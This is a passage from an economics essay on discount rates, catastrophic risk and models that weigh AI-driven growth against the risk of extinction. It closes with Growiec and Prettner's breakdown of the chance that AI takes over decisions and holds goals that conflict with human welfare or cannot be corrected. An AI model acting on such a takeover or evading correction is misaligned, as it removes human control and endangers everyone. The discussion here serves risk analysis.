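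Weitzman concluded that Stern might be "right for the wrong reasons". He argued that uncertainty about the correct rate makes a rate near Stern's reasonable for the far future, without assuming that generations have equal worth. Ackerman cautions that a schedule that starts high and declines still applies the high rates to the first few decades, which permanently reduces the weight given to a loss in 100 years.

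### The chance of extinction inside ρ

Stern's team interpreted their 0.1% as the probability per year that the world ends, not as impatience, so future welfare counts for less only because there may be nobody there to enjoy it. Even someone who rejects all pure time preference can accept this. Ackerman notes that the number itself was arbitrary. It implies about a one in ten chance of extinction over a century. The astronomer Martin Rees had put civilisation's chance of surviving the century at 50:50, which the team converted to 0.7% a year.

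Including the extinction hazard in ρ is harmless when evaluating a sea wall, which can't affect whether humanity survives. It is a serious error when evaluating a policy to reduce extinction risk, because it treats as fixed the quantity that the policy is meant to change.

The other part of ρ matters just as much. Suppose each year's welfare is the same for as long as people survive, and write h for the hazard rate and δ for any further pure time preference. The future is then worth 1/(h + δ) years of present welfare. If h is 0.2% and δ is zero, this is 500 years, and halving the hazard doubles it to 1,000 years. If δ is 1.5%, the future is worth 58.8 years, and halving the hazard raises it to 62.5 years, a gain of about 6%.

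This example assumes that the hazard stays lower for ever, but a safety policy for AI might reduce it for only a decade. Halving the hazard for ten years raises the value of the future by about 1%, with or without the extra 1.5% discounting. That gain is worth five years of present welfare (1% of 500 years) without the extra discounting and just over half a year with it, so a δ of 1.5% makes the same reduction in risk worth about a ninth as much.

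Extinction risk raises the discount rate, but the risk of a catastrophe that people survive lowers it. A 1% annual chance that everyone dies raises the rate by one percentage point, because a payment due next year would be worthless if everyone were dead. A 1% annual chance that consumption halves lowers the rate by 1.4 points, because with η at 1.25 a dollar would be worth about 2.4 times as much after the collapse. An analyst who adds "catastrophic risk" to a discount rate without separating collapse from extinction may get the sign of the adjustment wrong.

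For years, the British Treasury's discount rate included 1% for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom note that this 1% mixed extinction, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts. If all of it were an annual risk of extinction, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. Freeman and Groom's own formula treats rare disasters mainly as times when people are poor, and subtracts 0.5 percentage points from the rate.

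### Fast growth from AI

If AI raised growth in consumption per head to 10% a year, the Ramsey rule would give a discount rate of 10.1% with Stern's ρ and η, and 21.5% with Nordhaus's. A $100 loss ten years away would be worth $38 today at Stern's rate and $14 at Nordhaus's. At ordinary growth rates the choice between them hardly matters over a decade, but it matters much sooner when growth is fast, because the difference in η is multiplied by the growth rate.

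These rates apply to money lost by people who have become rich, and should not be applied directly to deaths. The sum that people would pay for a year of life is about u(C)/u′(C), the welfare from that year divided by the welfare from an extra dollar, so it rises as they grow richer. When that sum is discounted to the present, the growth in 1/u′(C) exactly cancels the ηg in the discount rate. A year of life lost at date t therefore counts for e^(−ρt)u(Cₜ), discounted only at ρ.

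The British Treasury has used a version of this reasoning for health. It discounted health benefits at 1.5% and most other benefits at 3.5%, because it held that the 2% wealth effect did not apply to health. Freeman and Groom would discount health at the same rate as everything else but let its monetary value grow. They point out that if this value grows by 2% a year, the results barely change. Both methods avoid the mistake of discounting future deaths at 10% because AI will make people rich, while holding the value of a life constant.

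A chance of extinction from AI also adds to the discount rate. At 1% a year, it would reduce the weight of a climate loss a century from now by about 63%, because there might be nobody left to suffer it. Fast growth would reduce that weight further. The prospect of transformative AI, good or bad, therefore makes long-lived investments in other problems look less attractive.

### What interest rates reveal about AI

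Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish turned this reasoning into a test of what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, first set out in 2023, they argue that people have little reason to save if they foresee either extinction or a boom that will soon make them rich anyway. In both cases they would rather spend or borrow, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise now.

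They supported the link to growth with data on inflation-protected bonds and growth forecasts from several countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. There is less evidence that fear of death raises rates. Because long-term real rates were low when they wrote, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades.

Recent British bond yields allow a rough version of the test. Freeman and Groom report that in June 2026 inflation-protected government bonds paid 1.7% a year over ten years and 2.2% over 30. Suppose there is a probability p that, before a bond pays out, AI causes either a boom so large that the payment hardly matters or a catastrophe that leaves nobody to receive it. Buyers would pay 1 − p times the normal price, which adds −log(1 − p)/T a year to the yield of a T-year bond. A 50% chance within ten years would add 6.9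 percentage points to a ten-year yield. With an actual yield of 1.7%, the normal yield would have to be about −5%, so bond prices clearly did not reflect that probability.

Smaller probabilities are much harder to exclude. A 10% chance within 30 years adds only 0.35 points to a 30-year yield. Freeman and Groom's formula gives 1.9% as the normal rate, but the ranges they consider plausible for its parts would allow anything from 0% to about 3%. If the normal rate were 0%, the same yields would be consistent with a 16% chance within ten years and a 48% chance within 30. Interest rates are therefore good evidence against a confident expectation of early transformation, but they are of little use for estimating the probabilities of a few per cent that matter most for safety spending.

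The link between AI and the yield is also open to doubt. Investors may not have thought seriously about AI, and a trader who correctly expects extinction can never collect on a bet that it will happen. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that she can still borrow and spend in the meantime, or profit from falling bond prices once other investors come to agree with her. But few people can borrow enough to move the market by themselves.

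Many savers might also not benefit from a boom. If AI greatly raised the incomes of people who own capital but reduced wages, workers who expected this would have good reason to save more. Average consumption would grow quickly but theirs would not, and their extra saving would hold interest rates down. Fear of a collapse that people survive would also increase saving and lower rates. Low interest rates can therefore be consistent with serious worry about AI, provided people worry more about poverty than extinction.

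Central banks and government borrowing also affect yields. Freeman and Groom say that quantitative easing, a bond-buying programme, strongly affected British yields in the years before their review. Anyone who attributes a rise in real rates from the low levels of those years to AI would first need to rule out the end of that programme as the cause.

### Official rates in late 2026

Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), guides how US agencies discount the effects of regulations. The 2003 version set two rates: 3%, based on how households trade present for later consumption, and 7%, based on the pre-tax return on private capital. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that OMB proposed 1.7% in its April 2023 draft, then replaced both rates with a single default of 2% in November. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the new rate fell gradually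 for distant effects, to 1.1% by the 2160s.

President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the 2023 version of the circular and restored the 2003 version, so 3% and 7% apply again, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a research group that monitors US environmental data and policy. At 2%, preventing $100 of harm a century from now is worth $14 today. At 3% it is worth $5.20, and at 7% about 12 cents. The 2003 circular lets agencies add a test at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations, but they must still report the results at 3% and 7%.

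OMB also publishes rates each year under Circular A-94, which is easy to confuse with Circular A-4. The 2026 rates are for narrow tasks such as deciding whether to lease or buy. OMB (2026) states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

Britain has moved in the other direction. Before the 2026 review, the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, used a discount rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth with η at 1, and 1% for catastrophic risk. The rate fell to 3% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that.

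Parashuraman reported for Reuters on 4 September 2026 that the Treasury would cut the headline rate to 3%. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, has since announced that the government made the change. The Treasury published its formal response to the review on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026).

Freeman and Groom reach 3% in a different way. They lower expected growth to 1.5% and raise η to 1.25. With 0.5% for time preference and −0.5% for rare disasters, this gives 1.875%. They compare this with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidance, and settle on 2%. They then add 1% because an average public project, like a share, returns less in bad times. This 1% is a premium for risk and, unlike the separate 1% in the old rate, does not include any chance that humanity ends.

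For projects that protect society from disasters, such as pandemic preparedness and defence against the largest terrorist attacks, they recommend a rate of 1.5%, with Treasury consent in each case. The rate would fall to 1% after 30 years and 0.75% after 75. Preventing $100 of harm 100 years from now is worth $5 today on the old British schedule, $8 on their schedule for standard projects and $34 on their schedule for disaster protection. Their argument covers AI safety spending to the extent that it prevents a collapse, because the benefits then go to people who would otherwise have been poor. It does not apply in the same way to extinction, because without the spending there would be no poor survivors to value the money.

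For effects beyond 125 years, the review recommends an explicit analysis of welfare instead of a discount rate, because small errors in the rate compound into huge differences in value. Since 2018, the Treasury has limited its present-value calculations to 125 years. If welfare is the same every year, that cutoff leaves out 15% of the value of the future at a ρ of 1.5%, and 88% at Stern's 0.1%.

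## Large losses with small probabilities

A war, a pandemic or a financial collapse does no damage in most years and enormous damage in a few. An economist can still convert such a risk into a drag on growth. Suppose that every year brings a probability p of a disaster that permanently removes a share b of output, and that another disaster can follow at any time. With log utility, each disaster lowers the log of consumption by −log(1 − b) for good. This happens p times a year on average, so the risk does as much harm as a steady drag of

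d = −p log(1 − b).

For other values of η, the model in Martin and Pindyck's 2015 paper implies

d = p × ((1 − b)^(1−η) − 1)/(η − 1).

The table compares the results of both formulas with the average loss, p × b, for a disaster with a probability of 1% a year.

| Share of output lost, b | Average loss per year, p × b | Drag with log utility (points) | Drag with η = 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
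| 30% | 0.30% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.90% | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 0.99% | 4.6 | 99 |
| 100% | 1.00% | no finite value | no finite value |

The choice of measure hardly matters when a disaster takes a tenth of output. It matters more for much larger losses, because the average loss can never exceed 1% a year. An official who relies on the average would rate a 99% loss as only slightly worse than a 90% loss, although survivors would have a tenth as much to live on.

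No economy could have a drag of 99 points, and the conversion fails well before that. With η = 2, the equivalent level loss, d/(ρ + g), reaches 100% when the drag equals ρ + g. If ρ is 1.5% and growth is 2%, this happens at a drag of 3.5 points, which corresponds to a 1% yearly chance of losing 78% of output. Beyond that point, the expected harm from repeated disasters grows faster than discounting shrinks it, and expected welfare is minus infinity.

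The formulas also assume that disasters recur. If the disaster can happen only once, the drag with log utility shrinks to ρ/(ρ + p) times the figure in the table. When p is 1%, the drag is 60% of that figure if ρ is 1.5%, but 9% if ρ is Stern's 0.1%, because a lower ρ gives more weight to the distant centuries in which repeats would happen.

### Why the conversion fails at extinction

As b approaches 100%, −log(1 − b) grows without limit. A 99% loss gives a drag of 4.6 points, a 99.9% loss 6.9 points and a 99.99% loss 9.2 points. Analysts who model extinction as an almost total loss of consumption can therefore make the drag as large as they like by assuming a loss closer to 100%.

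None of those figures describes extinction. In an economy that produces $85,000 per head, a 99% loss leaves $850 a year, roughly what the poorest people live on now. A 99.99% loss leaves $8.50, which nobody could live on. Everyone would die at some level of loss between the two, but the formula would still calculate the lost welfare of survivors.

A finite figure needs a separate value for being alive, like the constant in Jones's 2023 paper. Suppose a year of life is worth v times a year's consumption, and ignore growth in incomes. With log utility, a yearly probability p of extinction then does as much harm as a drag of

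d = p × v × ρ/(ρ + p).

Martin and Pindyck put the usual estimates of the value of a statistical life at 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption. With p at 1% and ρ at 1.5%, that range gives a drag of 1.8 to 6 percentage points.

These figures are finite, but they are easy to misread. The economy might grow at full speed until the day it ended, so nobody would ever observe the drag. For extinction, the growth-equivalent is also a poor guide to how much anyone cares about the danger, because it falls as concern for the future rises. With v at 7, it is 4.2 percentage points at a ρ of 1.5% and 0.6 at 0.1%. A society that gives later generations more weight considers extinction worse, but its view of a permanent drag on growth worsens even more, so a smaller drag is as bad as the extinction risk.

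### What people would pay to remove economic disasters

Economists have used history and financial markets to try to estimate the cost of disasters that people survive. They start from the puzzle that shares have returned 5 to 7 percentage points a year more than safe bonds. Ordinary ups and downs in consumption seem too mild to explain why investors demand so much, but the fear of a rare, very bad event could explain it.

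Barro (2009), in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, built a model of this kind. It matches the observed returns on shares and bonds if people's aversion to risk is 3 to 4, on the same scale as η. In that model, society would willingly give up about 20% of GDP every year to eliminate rare disasters, and much less to eliminate ordinary fluctuations.

Barro based the disasters on his earlier work on 35 countries in the twentieth century, which had found a disaster probability of about 1.7% a year. Output per head fell by 15% to 64% in these disasters, with an average fall of 29%. The average loss is therefore about half a per cent a year. The 20% figure is much larger because each disaster in the model lowers output permanently and others follow, so the shortfall accumulates. Even with log utility and ρ at 3%, a 1.7% yearly chance of a 29% loss is equivalent to a permanent loss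 of about 18%.

Risk aversion has a less obvious effect, because η also sets the discount on losses to richer descendants. If growth is 2%, raising η from 1 to 4 in the calculation above lowers the permanent loss from 18% to 13%, because the heavier discounting outweighs the greater risk aversion. Barro used a more general function, named after Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil, that gives risk aversion and this discount separate parameters, so people can be very averse to risk without heavily discounting the future.

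Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, used the same kind of preferences but distrusted the historical record. Many of Barro's disasters belong to three events, the two world wars and the Great Depression, so he had far fewer independent cases than disasters. The catastrophes that worried Pindyck and Wang most, such as nuclear or biological terrorism, had little or no precedent.

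They therefore worked backwards from American economic and financial data for 1947 to 2008. In their model, sudden shocks permanently destroy a random share of the capital stock, which includes skills and patents as well as machines. Most shocks are small, and a catastrophe is one that destroys more than about 10 or 15%. They found the model's parameters in four steps:

- The spread of share returns, their lopsidedness and the frequency of extreme values give the rate and size of the shocks.
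- Given those, the extra return on shares gives the degree of risk aversion.
- The safe interest rate then gives people's willingness to shift consumption over time, their pure time preference, or some combination of the two.
- The growth rate and the split between consumption and investment give the rest.

Pindyck and Wang then calculated the largest permanent tax on consumption that people would accept to eliminate the shocks, or to cap their size.

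This method measures the disasters that investors consider, which may differ from the ones they face. No nuclear or biological catastrophe hit the United States between 1947 and 2008, so the estimated frequency of very large shocks depends on extending a curve fitted mostly to small ones. Share prices also provide little information about the risk of extinction, since no investment pays out afterwards.

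Other work supports a large figure without confirming Barro's. Martin and Pindyck cite a 2008 estimate by Ian Martin that uncertainty about consumption costs about 14%, mostly because of disasters. But Pindyck and Wang note that Martin Weitzman had explained the same market puzzle in 2007 without using any record of disasters. If investors have only limited data for estimating how variable returns are, that uncertainty alone could make them demand a high return. Weitzman then applied the idea to climate change and got a much more alarming result.

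### The dismal theorem

The argument in Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, has a statistical half and an economic half.

The statistical half concerns what people can learn about extreme outcomes. Suppose the log of future consumption follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a known spread. An outcome ten standard deviations below the average then has a probability of about 1 in 10²³. If an analyst has to estimate the spread from 11 observations, she must allow for a true spread wider than her estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a Student's t distribution, in which an outcome ten estimated standard deviations below the average has a probability of about one in a million. This distribution has a fat tail, which here means that the probability of a loss x falls like a power of x, such as 1/x¹⁰, instead of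 exponentially or faster. More observations raise the power, but Weitzman stressed that no finite number of them removes the fat tail.

The economic half is the standard utility function, in which a fall of x in log consumption makes an extra unit of consumption worth e^(ηx) times as much.

The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is the sum, over every possible x, of its value at x multiplied by the probability of x. The probability shrinks only as a power of x while the value grows exponentially, so the sum is infinite. Society should then give up almost all of its present consumption to guarantee one more unit in the bad future. Weitzman knew that extinction is not infinitely bad, so he put a lower limit on consumption and tied it to something like the value of a statistical life. The dismal theorem is that the expected value rises without bound as that limit approaches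 zero.

Nordhaus (2010), in a draft of a reply he published the following year, agreed that where the theorem holds, economists cannot apply standard tools such as cost-benefit analysis. But he argued that it holds only under limited conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay almost anything to remove even the tiniest chance of zero consumption from any cause, and no actual society behaves like that.

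The infinity comes from meaningless outcomes. With η = 1 and a tail that falls like 1/x¹⁰, going from x = 50 to x = 100 divides the probability by about a thousand and multiplies the value of an extra unit of consumption by 5 × 10²¹. But at x = 50, all of humanity together would consume only about two millionths of a cent a year. Also, once society had guaranteed itself one unit, consumption could not fall below that amount, so further units would have only a finite value.

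A floor on consumption makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on where the floor is set. Suppose there is a 1% chance of catastrophe at a single future date. If the catastrophe happens, the probability that less than a share z of consumption remains is z², so the average loss is a third of consumption. Halving z divides the probability by four, but with η = 4 it multiplies the harm by eight, so without a floor the expected harm is infinite. The table shows the share of its consumption at that date that society would give up to remove the risk, if it treats any outcome below the floor as if consumption were at the floor.

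| Floor, as a share of normal consumption | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| 36% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 68% |
| 0.01% | 85% |
| none | anything short of 100% |

The average loss is about a third in every row. The rows differ only in how the worst cases are treated, and these cases are too rare for anyone to choose between the treatments using data.

Weitzman argued in his defence that removing the infinity leaves a number that depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail, so the problem returns in another form. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular form he had given them. Nordhaus was right that the theorem does not justify unlimited spending. But Weitzman's point about the cutoff applies to every estimate that depends heavily on a few terrible outcomes, including Anthoff and Tol's 1,277%, so an analyst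 should report the floor along with the result.

The philosopher Corey Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities a government should consider at all. The table fits this view, because someone who picks the 10% floor and someone who picks the 0.1% floor can agree on the chance of catastrophe and the average loss.

The 36% floor comes from a finite value of life. If a life is worth seven times lifetime consumption, as in Pindyck and Martin's draft on catastrophes that kill, the standard function with η = 4 makes death as bad as a 64% cut in consumption. No outcome can then be worse than losing 64%, provided any worse outcome can be counted as death. This lowers the willingness to pay to 1.7%, but it also implies that in a country with $85,000 of output per head, people reduced to the equivalent of $30,000 would be no better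 off than dead. Most people in the world live on less than that and clearly don't see their lives that way. The equivalent cut is 88% with η = 2 and 99.9% with log utility, which is easier to believe. The risk aversion of 3 to 4 that explains share prices therefore cannot also describe how people feel about very large losses, unless the value of a life is much higher than the usual estimates.

### Several catastrophes at once

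All of these calculations treat one risk in isolation. Martin and Pindyck's two-date example showed that projects which pass separately can fail together, and their general rule explains why. For each catastrophe, let w be the willingness to pay to remove it and τ the cost, both as permanent shares of consumption. Define

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1,

which restate the benefit and the cost as percentage changes in welfare. The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

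(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

Benefits add, but costs multiply, because each new tax hurts people more when earlier taxes have already made them poorer.

One of their examples, with η = 2, shows how misleading a ranking can be. Removing catastrophe 1 is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Removing either catastrophe 2 or catastrophe 3 is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. This gives B = 1 and K = 0.5 for catastrophe 1, and B = 0.6 and K = 0.25 for each of the other two.

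| Catastrophes removed | Calculation | Net gain, as a permanent rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 2 / 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 only | 1.6 / 1.25 | 28% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.6 / 1.875 | 39% |
| 2 and 3 | 2.2 / 1.5625 | 41% |
| All three | 3.2 / 2.34 | 37% |

A government should choose the first project if it can afford only one, but leave it out if it can choose any combination. Starting with the most valuable project and then asking what to add would therefore lead to the wrong choice.

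Many small projects together can cause the same problem. If preventing each of many minor catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, the best policy is to prevent 17 of them when η is 2 and six when η is 4. With log utility, every project worth more than it costs should go ahead.

Few policies eliminate a risk, but the rule also applies to those that only reduce it. Halving the probability of a catastrophe is always worth more than half as much as eliminating the risk. With η = 2, if eliminating a risk is worth 50% of consumption, halving it is worth 33%.

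Martin and Pindyck then applied the rule to seven real dangers, setting both ρ and growth at 2%. I calculated the drags in the table by applying the log formula to Martin and Pindyck's inputs.

| Catastrophe | Expected number per year | Average loss | Drag, log utility (points) | Cost of averting | Worth averting, η = 2 | Worth averting, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 0.40 | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
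| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 0.10 | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.6% | 0.24 | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3.0% | 0.13 | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1.0% | 0.17 | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1.0% | 0.14 | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1.0% | 0.03 | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| All seven together | | | 1.2 | 16% | 33.9% | 44.2% |

The separate drags add up to the total drag, but the separate figures for willingness to pay do not add up to the total willingness to pay. They sum to 46% when η is 2 and to 91% when it is 4.

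Each project passes the ordinary test on its own. Yet with η = 2, society should avert only five of the seven catastrophes, leaving out climate and earthquakes. With η = 4, it should avert only the climate catastrophe, the virus, nuclear terrorism and floods. Averting the climate catastrophe becomes worthwhile because its losses are rare but large, and a higher η gives more weight to the worst cases. The best set to avert can also change completely with η. In an experiment with eight invented catastrophes, it was best to avert three of them at η = 3, but only a different one, "doomsday", at η = 5.

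Martin and Pindyck call their inputs rough, and the inputs look too high. In the model, the seven catastrophes together would cut average growth from 2% a year to 0.9%. Part of that reduction comes from counting deaths as lost consumption, which growth statistics would not show. Even so, the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, a figure that already includes the effects of its floods, storms and epidemics. The ranking therefore illustrates the method but is a weak basis for neglecting any particular danger.

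To include deaths, Martin and Pindyck assumed that a catastrophe that kills a small share of the population is as bad as one that cuts consumption by five times that share. A fixed multiple cannot hold for large death tolls, because killing a fifth of the population would then be equivalent to a total loss of consumption. Their later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, treats deaths and lost consumption as separate harms in one model. In that model, avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption. As in the two-date example, pandemics and economic disasters each raise the value of preventing the other, so an agency that studies only one of them will undervalue preventing it.

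### Aversion to losing the whole future

In the standard approach, people dislike risk to their consumption at each date, but society is neutral about risk to total welfare. A coin toss between a long, good future and no future is then as good as a certain future with half the welfare of the long one.

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2015), in *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?*, compared this with preferences that are averse to risk in total welfare but include no pure time preference. As a made-up example, suppose history will contain 100 units of welfare, or only 20 if there is a collapse, and the chance of collapse is 1%. A risk-neutral society would give up 0.8 units to remove the risk. A risk-averse society that values a history with total welfare W at 1 − e^(−0.05W) would give up 8.6 units.

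Bommier and colleagues put both kinds of preferences into a model of economic growth in which pollution raises the probability of an irreversible collapse. They define such a collapse as one that nobody can prepare for, since investment today does nothing to improve life afterwards. When pollution carries no risk of collapse, both kinds of preferences can produce the same economy, with the same saving and interest rate. When it does, the preferences without impatience imply a much stricter policy. In an earlier version of *Models-as-usual for unusual risks?* (2013), switching to preferences without impatience had about the same effect on climate policy as multiplying the probability of collapse by 100.

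The two societies can look alike in ordinary times because aversion to risk in the total can lead to the same behaviour as impatience. If the future may end at any moment for reasons nobody controls, people who want to be sure of at least some welfare will take more of it early, just as impatient people would. Economists therefore cannot infer from interest rates which preferences people have, and Nordhaus's method of choosing a discount rate to match market behaviour leaves the value of preventing a collapse undetermined. Someone who rejects aversion to risk in the total can argue that each unit of welfare matters equally, whatever else happens, but this is an ethical position and an unstated assumption of the discounted-utility models.

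## Models that weigh AI's growth against extinction risk

AI might make people far richer, but it might also kill everyone, so a model of AI risk has to include both possibilities in the same calculation. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has modelled the growth side in detail. Its *GATE* (2025) describes an integrated assessment model that links the economy to the development of AI, much as DICE links the economy to the climate.

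### Growth without a damage function

GATE starts by converting investment into effective compute, the amount of calculation computers can do, adjusted for improvements in software. At the prices Epoch AI used, a leading AI chip cost about $30,000, and a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁸ operations a year. Research makes new chips more efficient and also improves software, which gets more out of every chip, including those already installed. Studies that Epoch AI cites find that the raw compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months.

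Effective compute then determines which tasks AI can do. Developers can use it to train a more capable system or to run an existing system for longer. In one of Epoch AI's examples, running a system with 100 times as much compute improves its abilities as much as training it with ten times as much. More training compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks, while more running compute mainly adds digital workers to each task.

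In GATE, human and automated labour, together with capital, produce output. Part of that output is invested in chips and research, which automates more tasks and raises output further. Several things slow this loop, including the cost of expanding chip production quickly, limits on energy and waste heat, and inputs such as land that cannot grow. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for everyone, sets investment to maximise the present value of consumption. Users can change the main assumptions in an online version, so GATE gives a range of projections that depend on those assumptions instead of one forecast.

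DICE multiplies output by 1 − D to account for climate damage. None of the three modules and two optional additions that Epoch AI describes for GATE has a similar term for an accident, an attack or a loss of control. One of the additions accounts for society investing too little in AI because a company doing the research does not collect all the benefits. A company would also not bear all the harm from a catastrophe, which would lead society to invest too much, but GATE leaves this effect out.

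In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add AI to DICE-2023. They count the damage from the extra warming that AI causes (0.1°C to 0.8°C by 2100 under weak climate policy), but not damage from any danger in the AI itself.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how long society should use a powerful AI that raises consumption but could cause human extinction. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance that everyone dies, and society can choose how many years to use the AI. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that the survivors' consumption stays constant afterwards.

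One more year of use raises consumption by g, and with probability h it costs everyone their lives. If a year of life is worth v times a year's consumption, the gain is g and the expected loss is h × v. Society should therefore stop when

v = g/h.

Population size and the discount rate cancel because they scale the gain and the loss equally. With growth (g) of 10% and a hazard (h) of 1%, g/h is 10. Jones puts v, the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption per head, at about 6 in the United States today, based on values of around $250,000 and around $40,000. As people grow richer, v rises, and the AI should run until v reaches 10.

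How long that takes depends on η. Write c for consumption as a multiple of today's.

| η | Value of a year of life, v | Consumption when v reaches 10 | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With η = 2, a year's welfare is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so unlimited wealth would raise welfare by a sixth, while extinction would remove all of it. With log utility, welfare has no ceiling because every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, and the planner keeps risking everyone's lives for another doubling long after people are dozens of times richer than today.

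Log utility also makes the decision very sensitive to the hazard. Doubling it from 1% to 2% a year, both invented figures, cuts the time the AI should run from 40 years to zero. At 2%, g/h is 5, which is below today's v, so the AI should never be switched on at any of the three values of η.

The rule implies that poorer people will accept a higher risk than richer people. With η = 2, someone on half the average consumption has a v of 2.5 and would switch the AI on at any hazard below 4% a year. Someone on twice the average has a v of 13 and would switch it on only below 0.8%. This assumes that the boom raises everyone's consumption by the same proportion. A poor person who expected to be left out would have no reason to accept any risk.

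Jones's society has no growth at all when the AI is off. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* lets the economy grow at 2% without AI and spreads the risk over time. With utility very close to logarithmic, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. Two things change in the log case. The AI now adds only the difference between the two growth rates, and extinction also destroys the ordinary growth that people would have had anyway. The stopping rule becomes

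v = (g − g₀)/h − g₀/ρ,

where g₀ is growth without AI. At a ρ of 4% this gives 15 years, at 2% it gives ten, and at 1% the planner never starts. So even log utility, the most reckless case in the table, can rule out the gamble once people have a decent alternative and care enough about the future.

### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adoption carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. Growth without AI is 2% a year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. In half the cases, AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

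| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In his 2025 slides, Jones summarises the results for η of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", which is true of the 1.9% figure but too low for the 4.9% figure.

The 7.1% for unlimited consumption follows from the ceiling on welfare, which is 7 when η = 2. Today's level is 6, so the most anyone could gain is 1, or 14% of the ceiling. After discounting, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which leaves 7.1%.

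The ceiling does not limit the value of longer lives. The model discounts the future at 1% a year for time and another 1% for deaths, so the future is worth 50 years of present welfare. Halving the death rate lowers the total discount to 1.5% and raises the value of the future to 67 years. A 25% chance of extinction would bring it back to 50. Nearly all of the 29% in the table therefore comes from the lower death rate, and only a few percentage points come from a fivefold increase in the growth rate.

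Jones found that giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. When he made the discount for time slightly negative, with η = 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brought only unlimited consumption, but rose from 30% to 91% if it also lengthened lives.

The 91% figure rests on the strong assumptions that AI would lower the death rate permanently and that nothing else ever would. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate a century later, the acceptable risk falls to about 39%. Almost all of that remainder comes from population growth, because the model fixes the birth rate, so a century of fewer deaths leaves the population permanently 65% larger. Someone who cares about how long people live, but not about how many people there are, would accept far less risk. The result supports counting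 medical progress among AI's benefits, but it gives anyone who cares about the distant future little reason to accept a 91% chance of extinction.

### What a planner would tolerate if AI took over

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, considers AI that takes over the main economic and political decisions. Their April 2026 version breaks the risk into four conditional probabilities:

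- p₁, that AI able to do all valuable work arrives within the period considered;
- p₂, that it then takes over decisions;
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start;
- p₄, that its goals seem right at first but later lead to disaster, and nobody can correct them.

The probability of doom is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If each of the four probabilities is 50%, the total is 12.5% plus 6.25%, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey of experts that covers the four probabilities separately, and published guesses for the total range from zero to almost 100%. They therefore ask how much risk a planner should tolerate instead of estimating the risk itself.

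In their model, growth is 1.75% a year without a takeover and between 5% and 40% with one, because an automated economy can expand as fast as it builds computers and robots. They argue that people cannot have explosive growth and keep control, because slow human decisions would hold growth back. If AI could instead raise growth substantially with people still in charge, the planner would have a better alternative and should tolerate less risk.

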